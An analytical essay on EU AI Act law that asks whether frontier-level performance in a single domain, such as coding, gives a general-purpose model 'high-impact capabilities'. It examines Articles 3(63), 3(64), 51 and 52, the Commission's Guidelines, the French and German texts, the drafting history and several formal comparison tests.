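# Whether frontier performance in a single domain is enough for a high-impact capability finding under the EU AI Act

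## What is a high-impact capability finding, and when does a lead in one domain matter?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind many of those products, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also test them adversarially, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These extra duties usually depend on a finding that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act ties that term to the level of the most advanced models, but the definition does not settle whether a model has to reach that level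 in every domain or only in one.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run). The model writes code as well as any in the world, but it is well behind the leaders in science, mediocre at legal reasoning, and poor in most languages other than English. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP. This model is below that threshold, so its training compute does not settle whether it has such capabilities. If its coding alone gives it high-impact capabilities, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks; otherwise, the model is an ordinary general-purpose model and the company need not notify anyone.

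Such a model is plausible. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They doubt that this lets a model skip several generations of scaling. But a company that puts all of this effort into one field presumably has a smaller gap to close there than a company trying to catch the leaders in every field.

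### The statutory chain

Three definitions and one classification rule determine whether an AI model is subject to the heavier duties. The European Commission's online edition of the Act has the definitions in *Article 3* and the rule that uses them in *Article 51*.

1. General-purpose AI model (Article 3(63)). The model must display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many different downstream products. A model that fails here never reaches the later steps, however strong it is in its own field.
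2. High-impact capabilities (Article 3(64)). A model has them if what it can do equals or surpasses what has been "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
3. Systemic risk (Article 3(65)). This is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.
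4. Classification (Article 51(1)). A general-purpose model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short, by either of two routes.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model is also in the class if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, its expert advisory body. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

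Article 51(1)(a) requires only high-impact capabilities for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also includes market impact and the potential to spread, but Article 51(1)(a) does not repeat these as conditions. The provider of a model with high-impact capabilities can avoid classification only by showing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Whether Article 3(64) requires breadth, and how much, therefore largely determines which providers owe the heavier duties.

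Under Article 51(2), a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so a company that trains a mid-sized model further on code adds to the total. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^25 would take roughly a thousand of them running continuously for a year.

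Compute is a convenient test because a provider can estimate it before training starts and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter on those grounds but call it a crude proxy for risk. It is also limited as a test for a model with one outstanding strength, because the total number of operations does not show what the model learned to do. A video generator and a chatbot with the same total fall under the same presumption. Article 51 sets a single threshold for all fields, whereas the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

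Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It must do this through delegated acts, which are Commission measures that amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law. The drafting is slightly odd, since paragraph 1 contains no numerical threshold to amend. The power over benchmarks matters here because adopting a separate benchmark for each field would come close to a single-domain test, while adopting one composite score would amount to an all-round test. But the Commission cannot use Article 51(3) to change the definition in Article 3(64), and any benchmark would have to be compatible with that definition.

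### What follows from classification

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets it or the provider learns that it will. This duty applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whether it was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must also keep and publish a list of systemic-risk models.

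Article 55 sets out the substantive duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Annex XI requires extra technical documentation. Articles 53 and 54 exempt providers of most openly released models from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the Union, but these exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models. For a small company that gives away the weights of a very good coding model, losing the exemptions may be the most noticeable change.

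These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider that misjudges the breadth of the test therefore now risks a fine, which the Commission could not impose during the first year.

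### What the 2026 amendments changed

Between those two years, the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions of company sizes, but leaves points 63 to 65 unchanged. The amendments then go from Article 50 directly to Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice, so Articles 51, 52 and 55 are also unchanged. Annex XIII is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

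The Omnibus did not change the test for high-impact capabilities. This is weak evidence for any particular reading of the test, though one could argue that the legislators were content with the wording because they left it alone while amending the Act. The recitals describe targeted amendments to solve implementation problems, mainly missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities for high-risk systems, and the breadth of Article 3(64) was not among those problems.

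Recital 31 of the Omnibus confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models under Article 88. The Commission, rather than each of the 27 member states, will therefore decide what counts as a high-impact capability, although the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on the definition's meaning.

### Two readings

On the single-capability reading, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models in any one capability, so the coding model qualifies despite its weakness in law and languages. On the breadth reading, a model has to match the most advanced models across its capabilities, either in each one or overall, and the coding model does not qualify. There are positions in between, such as comparing a model only with others that handle the same kind of input and output.

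The single-capability reading could cover a model because it excels at something harmless, while the breadth reading could exclude a model whose one great strength is dangerous, such as finding flaws in other people's software.

The choice also affects how many models the Commission has to supervise, since every field has its own leaders. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-governmental organisation, argued in the same article that such limited resources should go to the few providers developing the most capable models. Her argument is about priorities rather than the meaning of Article 3(64), but it could explain why a regulator might hesitate to adopt a reading that increases the number of models it must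 supervise.

For most models, the choice between the two readings makes no difference. A flagship model at or near the top in everything satisfies both, and a small generalist that leads in nothing satisfies neither. If a model is above 10^25 FLOP and its provider accepts the presumption, there is no need to assess how broad its capabilities are. The disagreement affects specialist models, meaning models at or near the frontier in one domain or modality and clearly behind it elsewhere, in three situations.

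### A specialist below the compute threshold

The coding model from the beginning is in this position. No presumption applies, so the provider has to decide whether Article 51(1)(a) covers the model, and the two-week period runs even if the provider hasn't noticed that it does. This would be simple with compute, because a company knows roughly how large its training run will be. But comparing capabilities depends on what competitors have achieved, which the company doesn't control and sometimes can't measure.

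The comparison also shifts over time. Heim and Koessler argue that "the most advanced" models are those at the frontier at any given moment, because legislators who meant the frontier on a particular date would have named the date. If so, a coding model could meet the single-capability test when its developers finish it in March and fail it in April if a competitor releases something better. The breadth reading makes it much easier for the provider to avoid a high-impact finding, since a model that trails badly in science and law falls far short of the threshold.

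Biology may produce more cases of this kind than coding. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models. Many of those tools will fail the first step of the chain because they lack generality. Any that pass are likely to have been trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the compute presumption will not apply to them even if they lead their field.

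A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required breaches Article 52(1). The same paragraph allows the Commission to designate a model presenting systemic risks that it learns of but the provider has not reported.

### A specialist above the threshold that contests the presumption

The presumption would classify a video model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. Its provider could contest this by submitting arguments with its notification under Article 52(2). Article 52(3) puts the burden on the provider, so if the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

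The provider's best evidence will probably be test results showing that the model is ordinary at everything except video. On the breadth reading, these results rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. On the single-capability reading, they do not help the provider, because the lead in video is itself the high-impact capability. The provider must then make the harder argument that the model, despite having such capabilities, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

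The wording of Article 52(2) describes only that harder argument, that a model "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", presents no systemic risks. Heim and Koessler think this exception makes most sense for a model that is in the class on compute alone, because compute is a rough measure. It is unclear from Article 52(2) whether a provider can also deny that the model has high-impact capabilities, and a specialist would much prefer to argue that.

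### A specialist considered for designation

Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission makes the case for designating a model, using criteria in Annex XIII that range from the number of parameters to the number of business users. It needs this route less if the single-capability reading of Article 51(1)(a) is correct, because a general-purpose model that leads in one domain is then classified as having systemic risk without a Commission decision. Designation would then be useful mainly against a provider that failed to notify. If the breadth reading is correct, designation is the only way to classify such a model.

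In that event, designation depends largely on what "equivalent" means. It could require a model to be about as capable, all round, as the leading models, which would exclude specialists for the same reason that point (a) does, or it could allow a different profile of capabilities that matters as much. Heim and Koessler found the phrase undefined and "somewhat unclear". The Commission could also rely on the words "or an impact", since a model can have a very large impact through the number of people who use it without being the best at anything. A provider whose model has been designated under Article 52(4) must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, and can do so only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

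## Can a specialist model be a general-purpose AI model at all?

All three situations require the specialist to be a general-purpose AI model. A chess program that beats every human and every other program is not one, so it has no high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense, and the Commission cannot designate it either. The Act may still regulate a product that contains it, but the program's developer has none of the duties for general-purpose models.

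The chess program is easy to classify because it does one thing. Most of the specialist models that matter here are harder to classify because they do many different things within one field.

### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(63) does not specify how many tasks make up "a wide range of distinct tasks", or how well a model must perform them. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company cannot take a broadly capable model outside it by selling the model as a coding assistant.

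Recitals 97 to 99 elaborate on the definition of a general-purpose AI model. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, starts from these recitals. Under recital 97, the definition should be based on a model's key functional characteristics, in particular its generality and its competence at a wide range of tasks. Under recital 98, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and are trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting missing pieces. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly generate content such as text, audio, images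 or video.

These recitals are in some tension for a specialist model. Recital 98 sets no condition on the subject matter of the training data, so a large protein model such as ESM3 seems to satisfy its literal wording. Under Recital 97, however, the answer depends on what the model can do, and a very large model might still do only one thing. It seems best to treat size as evidence of generality, not as a substitute for it. The wording of Recital 98 supports this, since generality could be determined "inter alia" (among other things) by the number of parameters.

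### The Commission's indicative criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025; "the Guidelines") are its main attempt to make the definition usable. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In paragraphs 13 to 20, the Commission proposes an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission does not list the capabilities that a general-purpose model must have, because such models and their uses vary too much.

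The compute figure is meant to match recital 98. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so it combines the recital's two quantities into one number. According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data. A common approximation, which Burden and colleagues also use, puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text). A billion-parameter model would then reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, a very large amount of data for a model that small.

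The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP and raised the figure to 10^23 after a public consultation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In a footnote to the Guidelines, the Commission explains that its earlier examples included models that academic groups and non-profits had trained only for research, and that these did not represent what the Act should cover. The higher figure is still a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP in the compute presumption. The coding model from the beginning, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is at sixty times the higher figure.

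In the second part of the criterion, the Commission favours language, arguing that models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of visual output.

A footnote adds that "text" includes "code", so a coding model with enough compute meets the criterion even if it generates only code. The argument about language applies only partly to code, which can store knowledge and express reasoning but is not how people normally communicate. A model that can complete a line of Python may be unable to answer a question about anything else. This will not matter for most leading coding models, because users must be able to tell them in ordinary language what to build.

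Video generators are also covered if they take text prompts. A model that generates only protein sequences is not covered, because these are neither language in the Commission's sense nor images or video. Its provider would have no reason to think it is general-purpose unless the exception in paragraph 20 applied.

Under that exception, a model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose model if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, and a model that misses the criterion is one if it exceptionally has generality. In its answers to common questions about the Guidelines, the European Commission also calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A provider can therefore use compute and modality to judge whether its model is likely to be general-purpose, but the classification depends on the definition in Article 3(63).

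### What the examples exclude

The Commission illustrates this mainly with models trained using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the figure in the criterion. A model trained on a broad range of natural language is likely to be general-purpose. Eight models with the same compute are not, if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks:

- transcribing speech
- generating speech from text
- increasing the resolution of images
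- filling in damaged or missing parts of images
- playing chess or video games
- modelling weather or physical systems
- generating music from text prompts that include lyrics
- generating sound effects

According to the Commission, only the game and weather models fail the indicative criterion, while the other six meet it but are excluded because they are narrow. This is doubtful for the two image tools, because the criterion requires generating images from text and a model that sharpens photographs does not do that. The exception is therefore less rare for specialist models than the word suggests. A company with a narrow speech model has to consider what else the model can do as well as calculate its compute.

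The sound-effects example shows why the definition includes the word "competently". That model can produce speech, but the content is too poor to stay consistent through a brief conversation, so the Commission does not count speech towards the model's range. If a coding model writes bad legal memoranda, legal writing should presumably not count towards its range either.

The music example is harder to explain. A person can ask a music generator for a lullaby, an advertising jingle or a film score, just as they can ask an image generator for a logo, a portrait or a diagram. The Commission treats the variety of images as a wide range of tasks but treats generating music as a narrow set, even though recital 99 names audio alongside images. Perhaps it thinks images serve more kinds of downstream product, but it does not say so, and without some such reason the difference looks arbitrary.

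None of the examples is a coding model or a protein model. The weather model is the closest to a protein model, since it is also a high-compute scientific model with no language output. But forecasting rain and forecasting wind are more alike than, say, designing an enzyme and predicting the effect of a mutation, so the weather example is only weak evidence about whether a protein model is general-purpose.

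### Four ways to count distinct tasks

A field can contain one task or hundreds, depending on how finely one divides it. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) examined this problem while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The paper is about general-purpose systems rather than models, but the phrase "distinct tasks" remains in Article 3(63), and the paper's four approaches still apply to it.

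1. *Quantity.* A regulator draws up a list of tasks and sets a minimum number that a system must be able to perform. One proposal that they discuss suggests ten.
2. *Performance.* The regulator asks how well the system performs the tasks, usually with benchmarks. Simple autocomplete software could in theory write a complex report, but it would do it badly.
3. *Adaptability.* The regulator asks how easily the system learns new tasks, for instance from a few examples or a short instruction.
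4. *Emergence.* The regulator looks for abilities that appear as developers scale a system up, without anyone having trained it for them.

For coding, the quantity approach can give almost any answer, depending on how finely tasks are divided. One of the lists that Uuk and colleagues consider, from the American occupational database O*NET, has 19,500 task statements, while another from the same database has about 300 broader work activities. On the long list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. At that level of detail, writing a function, finding a bug, testing a program, translating it into another programming language and documenting it would also be separate tasks. On a coarse list, they might all count as software development. Burden and colleagues observe that coarse and fine tasks can give the same result if the meaning of a "wide range" is adjusted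 to match, but the Act does not specify how finely to divide tasks or how many make a wide range.

Adaptability avoids some of this difficulty because it does not need a complete list. Uuk and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its developers had limited the game to role-playing, but users found prompts that gave access to GPT-3's other abilities. A coding assistant built on a broad language model is in much the same position. A model trained from the beginning to fill in missing lines of code might not be, since users might have no way to ask it for anything else.

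If a coding model can solve logic puzzles it wasn't trained on, that emergent ability is evidence of generality, but a lack of such abilities doesn't prove that a model is narrow. Uuk and colleagues would treat a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, although they think it best to use all four together. That rule makes it easier to count specialist models as general-purpose. They also warn that developers could deliberately stay below a threshold to avoid scrutiny. A company with a strong coding model would have the same incentive to call it a narrow tool.

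### Is breadth inside one field enough?

The European Commission came close to answering this question before it wrote the Guidelines. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers published that December, states that a model can achieve significant generality within a single modality if the modality is flexible enough, and that a model developed or fine-tuned to be particularly good at a specific task can achieve it too. In a spring 2025 version, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the second point also covers models that are particularly good at "a number of tasks in a specific domain".

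This clearly means that a specialised model can still be general. It is less clear that tasks within the domain are enough to make it general. If a company trains a broad language model further on code, the model is general because of what it could already do. The Guidelines support this result, since the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. But the sentence in the questions and answers also covers models "developed" for a domain, which could include a model trained only on that domain. The Commission did not repeat the sentence in the Guidelines, so it is weak authority for the view that tasks within one domain are enough.

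Burden and colleagues propose a more principled test, which measures generality across four cognitive abilities instead of across subjects: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, which would exclude the chess and weather models. They then rate how much each test question demands of each ability, and score a model on an ability by the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Competence in one modality is enough, so a model that can reason in text need not also reason in speech.

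On this approach, a coding model could be general without knowing any law or biology. To repair a large program, it may have to find the relevant lines, understand a user's complaint, learn the conventions of the existing code and reason about what the program will do when it runs. Those activities use all four abilities. A music generator might use very few of them, which would justify the Commission's music example better than counting songs does.

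Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities to decide how much ability is enough. They consider averaging the four results or requiring a pass in a certain number of abilities, such as three out of four. They suggest that a level of 4.0 matches the intuition about which models are truly general, and give OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. But they report an average of 3.90 for GPT-4o and 3.73 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters averages 4.13. Under a strict cutoff of 4.0 on the average, Llama would not be a general-purpose model, even though it has 405 times the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. That would be hard to defend, which suggests that a workable minimum has to be lower. All the models they tested were language models with fairly even profiles, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would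 classify a real specialist.

The Commission did not adopt this method, though it has left open the use of benchmarks in future. Until then, the most sensible conclusion is that breadth within one field is enough if the tasks differ in what they require and the model can take new instructions, but not if the tasks are variations on a single operation. Most leading coding models would easily pass this test. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reaches a similar practical conclusion in *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, which says that the criterion may capture specialised systems that companies had not considered general-purpose. The conclusion about breadth is not certain, however, because "significant generality" remains undefined, as Technology's Legal Edge emphasises in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

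### Does the generality requirement already secure breadth?

Supporters of the single-capability reading can argue that the Act deals with breadth in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, and with the level of capability in Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities. On this reading, any model assessed under Article 3(64) is already broad, so requiring it to show breadth again would test the same property twice.

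This argument answers one objection to the single-capability reading, that it would impose the heavier duties on every program that is the best in the world at something. On this argument, chess engines, weather models and transcription tools are not general-purpose AI models, so they are excluded before anyone compares them with the frontier.

But the argument conflates two different amounts of breadth. Article 3(63) requires competence at many tasks, while the breadth reading of Article 3(64) requires frontier-level ability, either in each capability or overall. Recital 98 associates the lower standard with a billion parameters, and the Commission associates it with 10^23 FLOP. A model can meet that standard and still be far behind the frontier in everything, so asking whether it is broad enough to be general-purpose does not duplicate asking whether its general level of ability is among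 the highest. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* accordingly proposes a separate measurement for high-impact capabilities.

Suppose a small language model, trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, can summarise, answer questions and draft letters competently, and translates into Maltese better than any other model. It is a general-purpose model by ordinary standards. On the single-capability reading, it also has high-impact capabilities, even though Maltese translation is its only lead and its general abilities are years behind the frontier. The generality requirement does not prevent this result, because the model's breadth is unrelated to its lead in translation.

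How much breadth Article 3(63) guarantees also depends on how strictly the Commission applies its generality requirement. If many different coding tasks are enough for generality, the article guarantees little breadth, and supporters of the single-capability reading cannot rely on it much. If the Commission required competence across several fields, the guarantee would be stronger, but fewer specialist models would be assessed for high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64).

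This shows that a second breadth requirement would have a purpose, but whether the legislators included one depends on the wording of Article 3(64).

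## What does the wording of Article 3(64) allow?

To count as high-impact under Article 3(64), capabilities must "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The legislators could have largely settled how broad those capabilities must be by writing "any capability" or "overall capabilities". They wrote neither, so the argument has to rely on smaller details of the wording, such as plurals, articles and word order.

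### The definition phrase by phrase

The definition begins with the plural "capabilities", without "the", and the test in Article 51(1)(a) is whether a model "has" them. In ordinary English, a plural of this kind after "has" usually means "some". A woman who has friends who speak Polish may also have friends who don't. Likewise, a model has high-impact capabilities once some of its capabilities reach the required level, even if the rest do not. This is the best textual argument for the single-capability reading. The plural hardly weakens it, because a model that leads in coding can usually write, test and repair programs, which are several capabilities.

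The standard of comparison, however, does have a definite article, since the text refers to "the capabilities recorded in" the leading models. A plural with "the" usually means all of the things it refers to. If a shop promises to match the prices in a rival's catalogue, customers expect it to match every price. On this view, a model must match everything the leading models can do, which is the strictest form of the breadth reading.

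People who hear the whole sentence probably understand something in between. Suppose a town advertises a hospital with facilities that match those in the country's best hospitals. Patients would expect the facilities to be roughly as good overall, so they would feel misled if only the car park were that good, but most would forgive a missing scanner. Ordinary usage therefore weakly favours breadth. Patients might be less annoyed if the one outstanding facility were the heart surgery unit, so their reaction depends partly on what they want a hospital for.

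"Match or exceed" is easy to apply to a single number. When several capabilities are compared, a model can be ahead of its rival in one and behind in another, and then it neither matches nor exceeds the rival in any simple sense. Article 3(64) also doesn't specify how close a match must be, although a difference of half a percentage point on a benchmark may be noise. A model could not "exceed" the most advanced models if it always counted as one of them, so the comparison needs a list of leading models drawn up before the new model joins it.

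"Recorded" suggests that someone has tested the leading models and written down the results, so an ability that nobody has tested in them sets no standard for other models to match. Article 3(64) does not specify who must keep the record or whether it must be public, so it is unclear whether a competitor's private results count.

In the last phrase, "most advanced" describes models, so a regulator must first pick out certain models as wholes and then look at what they can do. If the legislators had written "the most advanced capabilities recorded in general-purpose AI models", the regulator would look instead at the best result in each field, whichever model achieved it. A model still in the laboratory presumably does not count as one of the most advanced models, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

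Under the single-capability reading, this word order sets the standard in each field at the level of the leading all-round models, which may be well below the best in the world. If those models are poor at designing proteins, a general-purpose biology model could outperform them at it while being mediocre among biology tools. The reading could therefore extend beyond the leader in each field to any general-purpose model with a skill that the leading developers have neglected.

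*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early commentary on the December 2023 political agreement, also treats the reference group as whole models. It describes the definition as a rough attempt to capture the current "frontier" models, the kind that concern the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The benchmarks it discusses are mostly general leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena. This supports reading "most advanced" as a description of whole models, but it does not establish how much of their ability a new model has to match.

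### The French and German texts

In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that all language versions of a Community law are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. If the versions differ, the Court looks at the purpose and general scheme of the law. The table compares the English wording of Article 3(64) with the French text in the Official Journal (European Union, 2024) and the German text in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German commentary on the Act (Ukrow, 2025).

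| Element | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has | capabilities | des capacités | Fähigkeiten |
| Comparison | match or exceed | égales ou supérieures | entsprechen oder übersteigen |
| Standard | the capabilities recorded | aux capacités enregistrées | den festgestellten Fähigkeiten |
| Reference group | the most advanced models | les modèles les plus avancés | den fortschrittlichsten KI-Modellen |

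All three versions use an indefinite plural for the capabilities of the model under assessment and a definite plural for those of the leading models, so the tension between "some" and "all" is not specific to the English text. The French also confirms that "most advanced" describes the models, because "avancés" agrees with the masculine "modèles", not the feminine "capacités".

The French and German wording differs slightly. French "égales" means equal, which suggests amounts on a scale, while German "entsprechen" means to correspond and is a little looser. "Festgestellt" means established or found, so the German suggests a finding about the leading models more than an entry in a record. A supporter of rough overall parity might prefer the German, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. The other 21 official language versions are equally authoritative, and one of them may be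 clearer.

The German version also shows the danger of relying on one language. Article 3(64) defines "Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft", but Article 51 uses "Fähigkeiten mit hohem Wirkungsgrad", and "Wirkungsgrad" is the usual German word for the efficiency of a machine. A lawyer who read only the German could argue that the definition does not apply to the classification rule. Ukrow treats the difference as an editorial slip, because the English and French versions each use the same term in both places. That must be right, since otherwise Article 51(1)(a) would depend on an undefined term.

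### How the phrase entered the Act

Documents from 2023 show roughly when the phrase appeared. Ukrow did not find it in any of the definitions that the Commission, the Council (which represents the member states) and the European Parliament brought to their final negotiations. The Council had proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems, and Parliament had proposed rules for "foundation models", an earlier name for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Parliament had also defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model using computing resources above a very high threshold. The negotiators dropped that definition, but the compute presumption later used a similar idea.

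At first, "high-impact" described models. After a negotiating session on 24 October 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that negotiators seemed likely to agree on stricter duties for the most powerful models with a greater impact on society. These duties would have fallen mainly on leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that nobody had yet defined the criteria for calling a foundation model "high impact".

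France, Germany and Italy then opposed the plan, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Ukrow recounts that they wanted self-regulation without sanctions, but they did not get it.

By 28 November, "high-impact" described the models' capabilities rather than the models themselves. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note in which the Spanish Presidency sent a compromise text to the member states' representatives, already contains the definition in almost its final form. The only substantive difference is that the draft defined high-impact capabilities "in general purpose AI models", words that Article 3(64) omits but the European Commission's *Recital 111* keeps. The omission changes nothing, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose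 models.

This move could support either reading. The negotiators began with a class of powerful models and needed a way to identify it, which suggests a comparison between whole models. But a supporter of the single-capability reading could reply that the negotiators chose to define capabilities instead of models, and that this choice should affect how the definition is interpreted. The Presidency's explanation to the member states doesn't resolve this. It describes the initial classification as based on two numbers, the compute used for training and the number of business users. With these numbers available, the negotiators may not have thought much about how the definition would work on its own.

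The negotiators changed other parts of the text between the November note and the final Act:

- The compute presumption began at 10^26 FLOP and ended at 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26.
- The definition of a general-purpose model gained the requirement that it "displays significant generality".
- The draft explained why high-impact capabilities matter: people may not know or understand such a model's outputs when its developer releases it. This explanation disappeared from the definitions.
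- The draft had a separate route for models with a large reach, and it presumed such reach at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The final Act has no such route, and the figure is now in Annex XIII.

The negotiators added the words on generality to Article 3(63) late and left the definition of high-impact capabilities almost unchanged. This slightly supports the argument that the Act deals with breadth only in Article 3(63), but the negotiators may simply have wanted the definition of a "general-purpose" model to mention generality.

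The removal of the separate condition for reach is better evidence of how carefully the text was drafted. In November, designation covered models with "capabilities or impact equivalent to" those in two conditions, one about capabilities and one about reach. The final Article 51(1)(b) still refers to an equivalent impact, although the only remaining condition concerns capabilities. Recital 111 also still mentions reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Drafters who left these remnants probably did not choose every grammatical article and plural with care, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that rests on grammar alone, whichever reading it favours.

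### Five ways to run the comparison

Let c_d(m) be the score of model m in domain d, where higher is better. Let A be the group of most advanced general-purpose models, and let f_d be the best score that any model in A achieves in domain d. The single-capability reading and the breadth reading then give four possible tests.

1. *Some-domain test.* There is at least one domain d in which c_d(m) ≥ f_d. This is the single-capability reading.
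2. *Every-domain test.* In every domain d, c_d(m) ≥ f_d. The model must equal the best score in each field, even if different leading models achieved those scores.
3. *One-leader test.* There is a model a in A such that c_d(m) ≥ c_d(a) in every domain d. The new model must equal or beat one actual leader everywhere, but need not match the combined strengths of all the leaders.
4. *Weighted-total test.* w_1c_1(m) + w_2c_2(m) + … ≥ T, where each weight w_d shows how much a domain counts and T is a threshold. This is the overall-score reading, which allows strengths to offset weaknesses.

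The modality-by-modality reading adds a fifth test. For each modality k, such as text or video, the most advanced models that handle it form a separate group A_k. The regulator compares a model only with the group for its own modality, for instance by requiring a weighted total of at least T_k over the domains in k.

Invented scores for five models show how the first four tests differ. Group A consists of Leaders A and B, each domain has a weight of 1, and T is 240, the lower of the two leaders' totals.

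| Model | Coding | Science | Law | Total | Some-domain | Every-domain | One-leader | Weighted-total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 240 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Leader B | 80 | 90 | 75 | 245 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Coding specialist | 92 | 50 | 40 | 182 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Successor to Leader B | 81 | 90 | 76 | 247 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
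| All-rounder | 89 | 88 | 74 | 251 | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The coding specialist passes only the some-domain test. The all-rounder fails that test because it leads in no domain, even though it is within two points of the best score in every domain and has the highest total. So neither the single-capability reading nor the breadth reading covers every model the other covers, although people tend to think of the single-capability reading as the wider one. A regulator that applied only the some-domain test would supervise the coding specialist and miss what is arguably the best model in the table.

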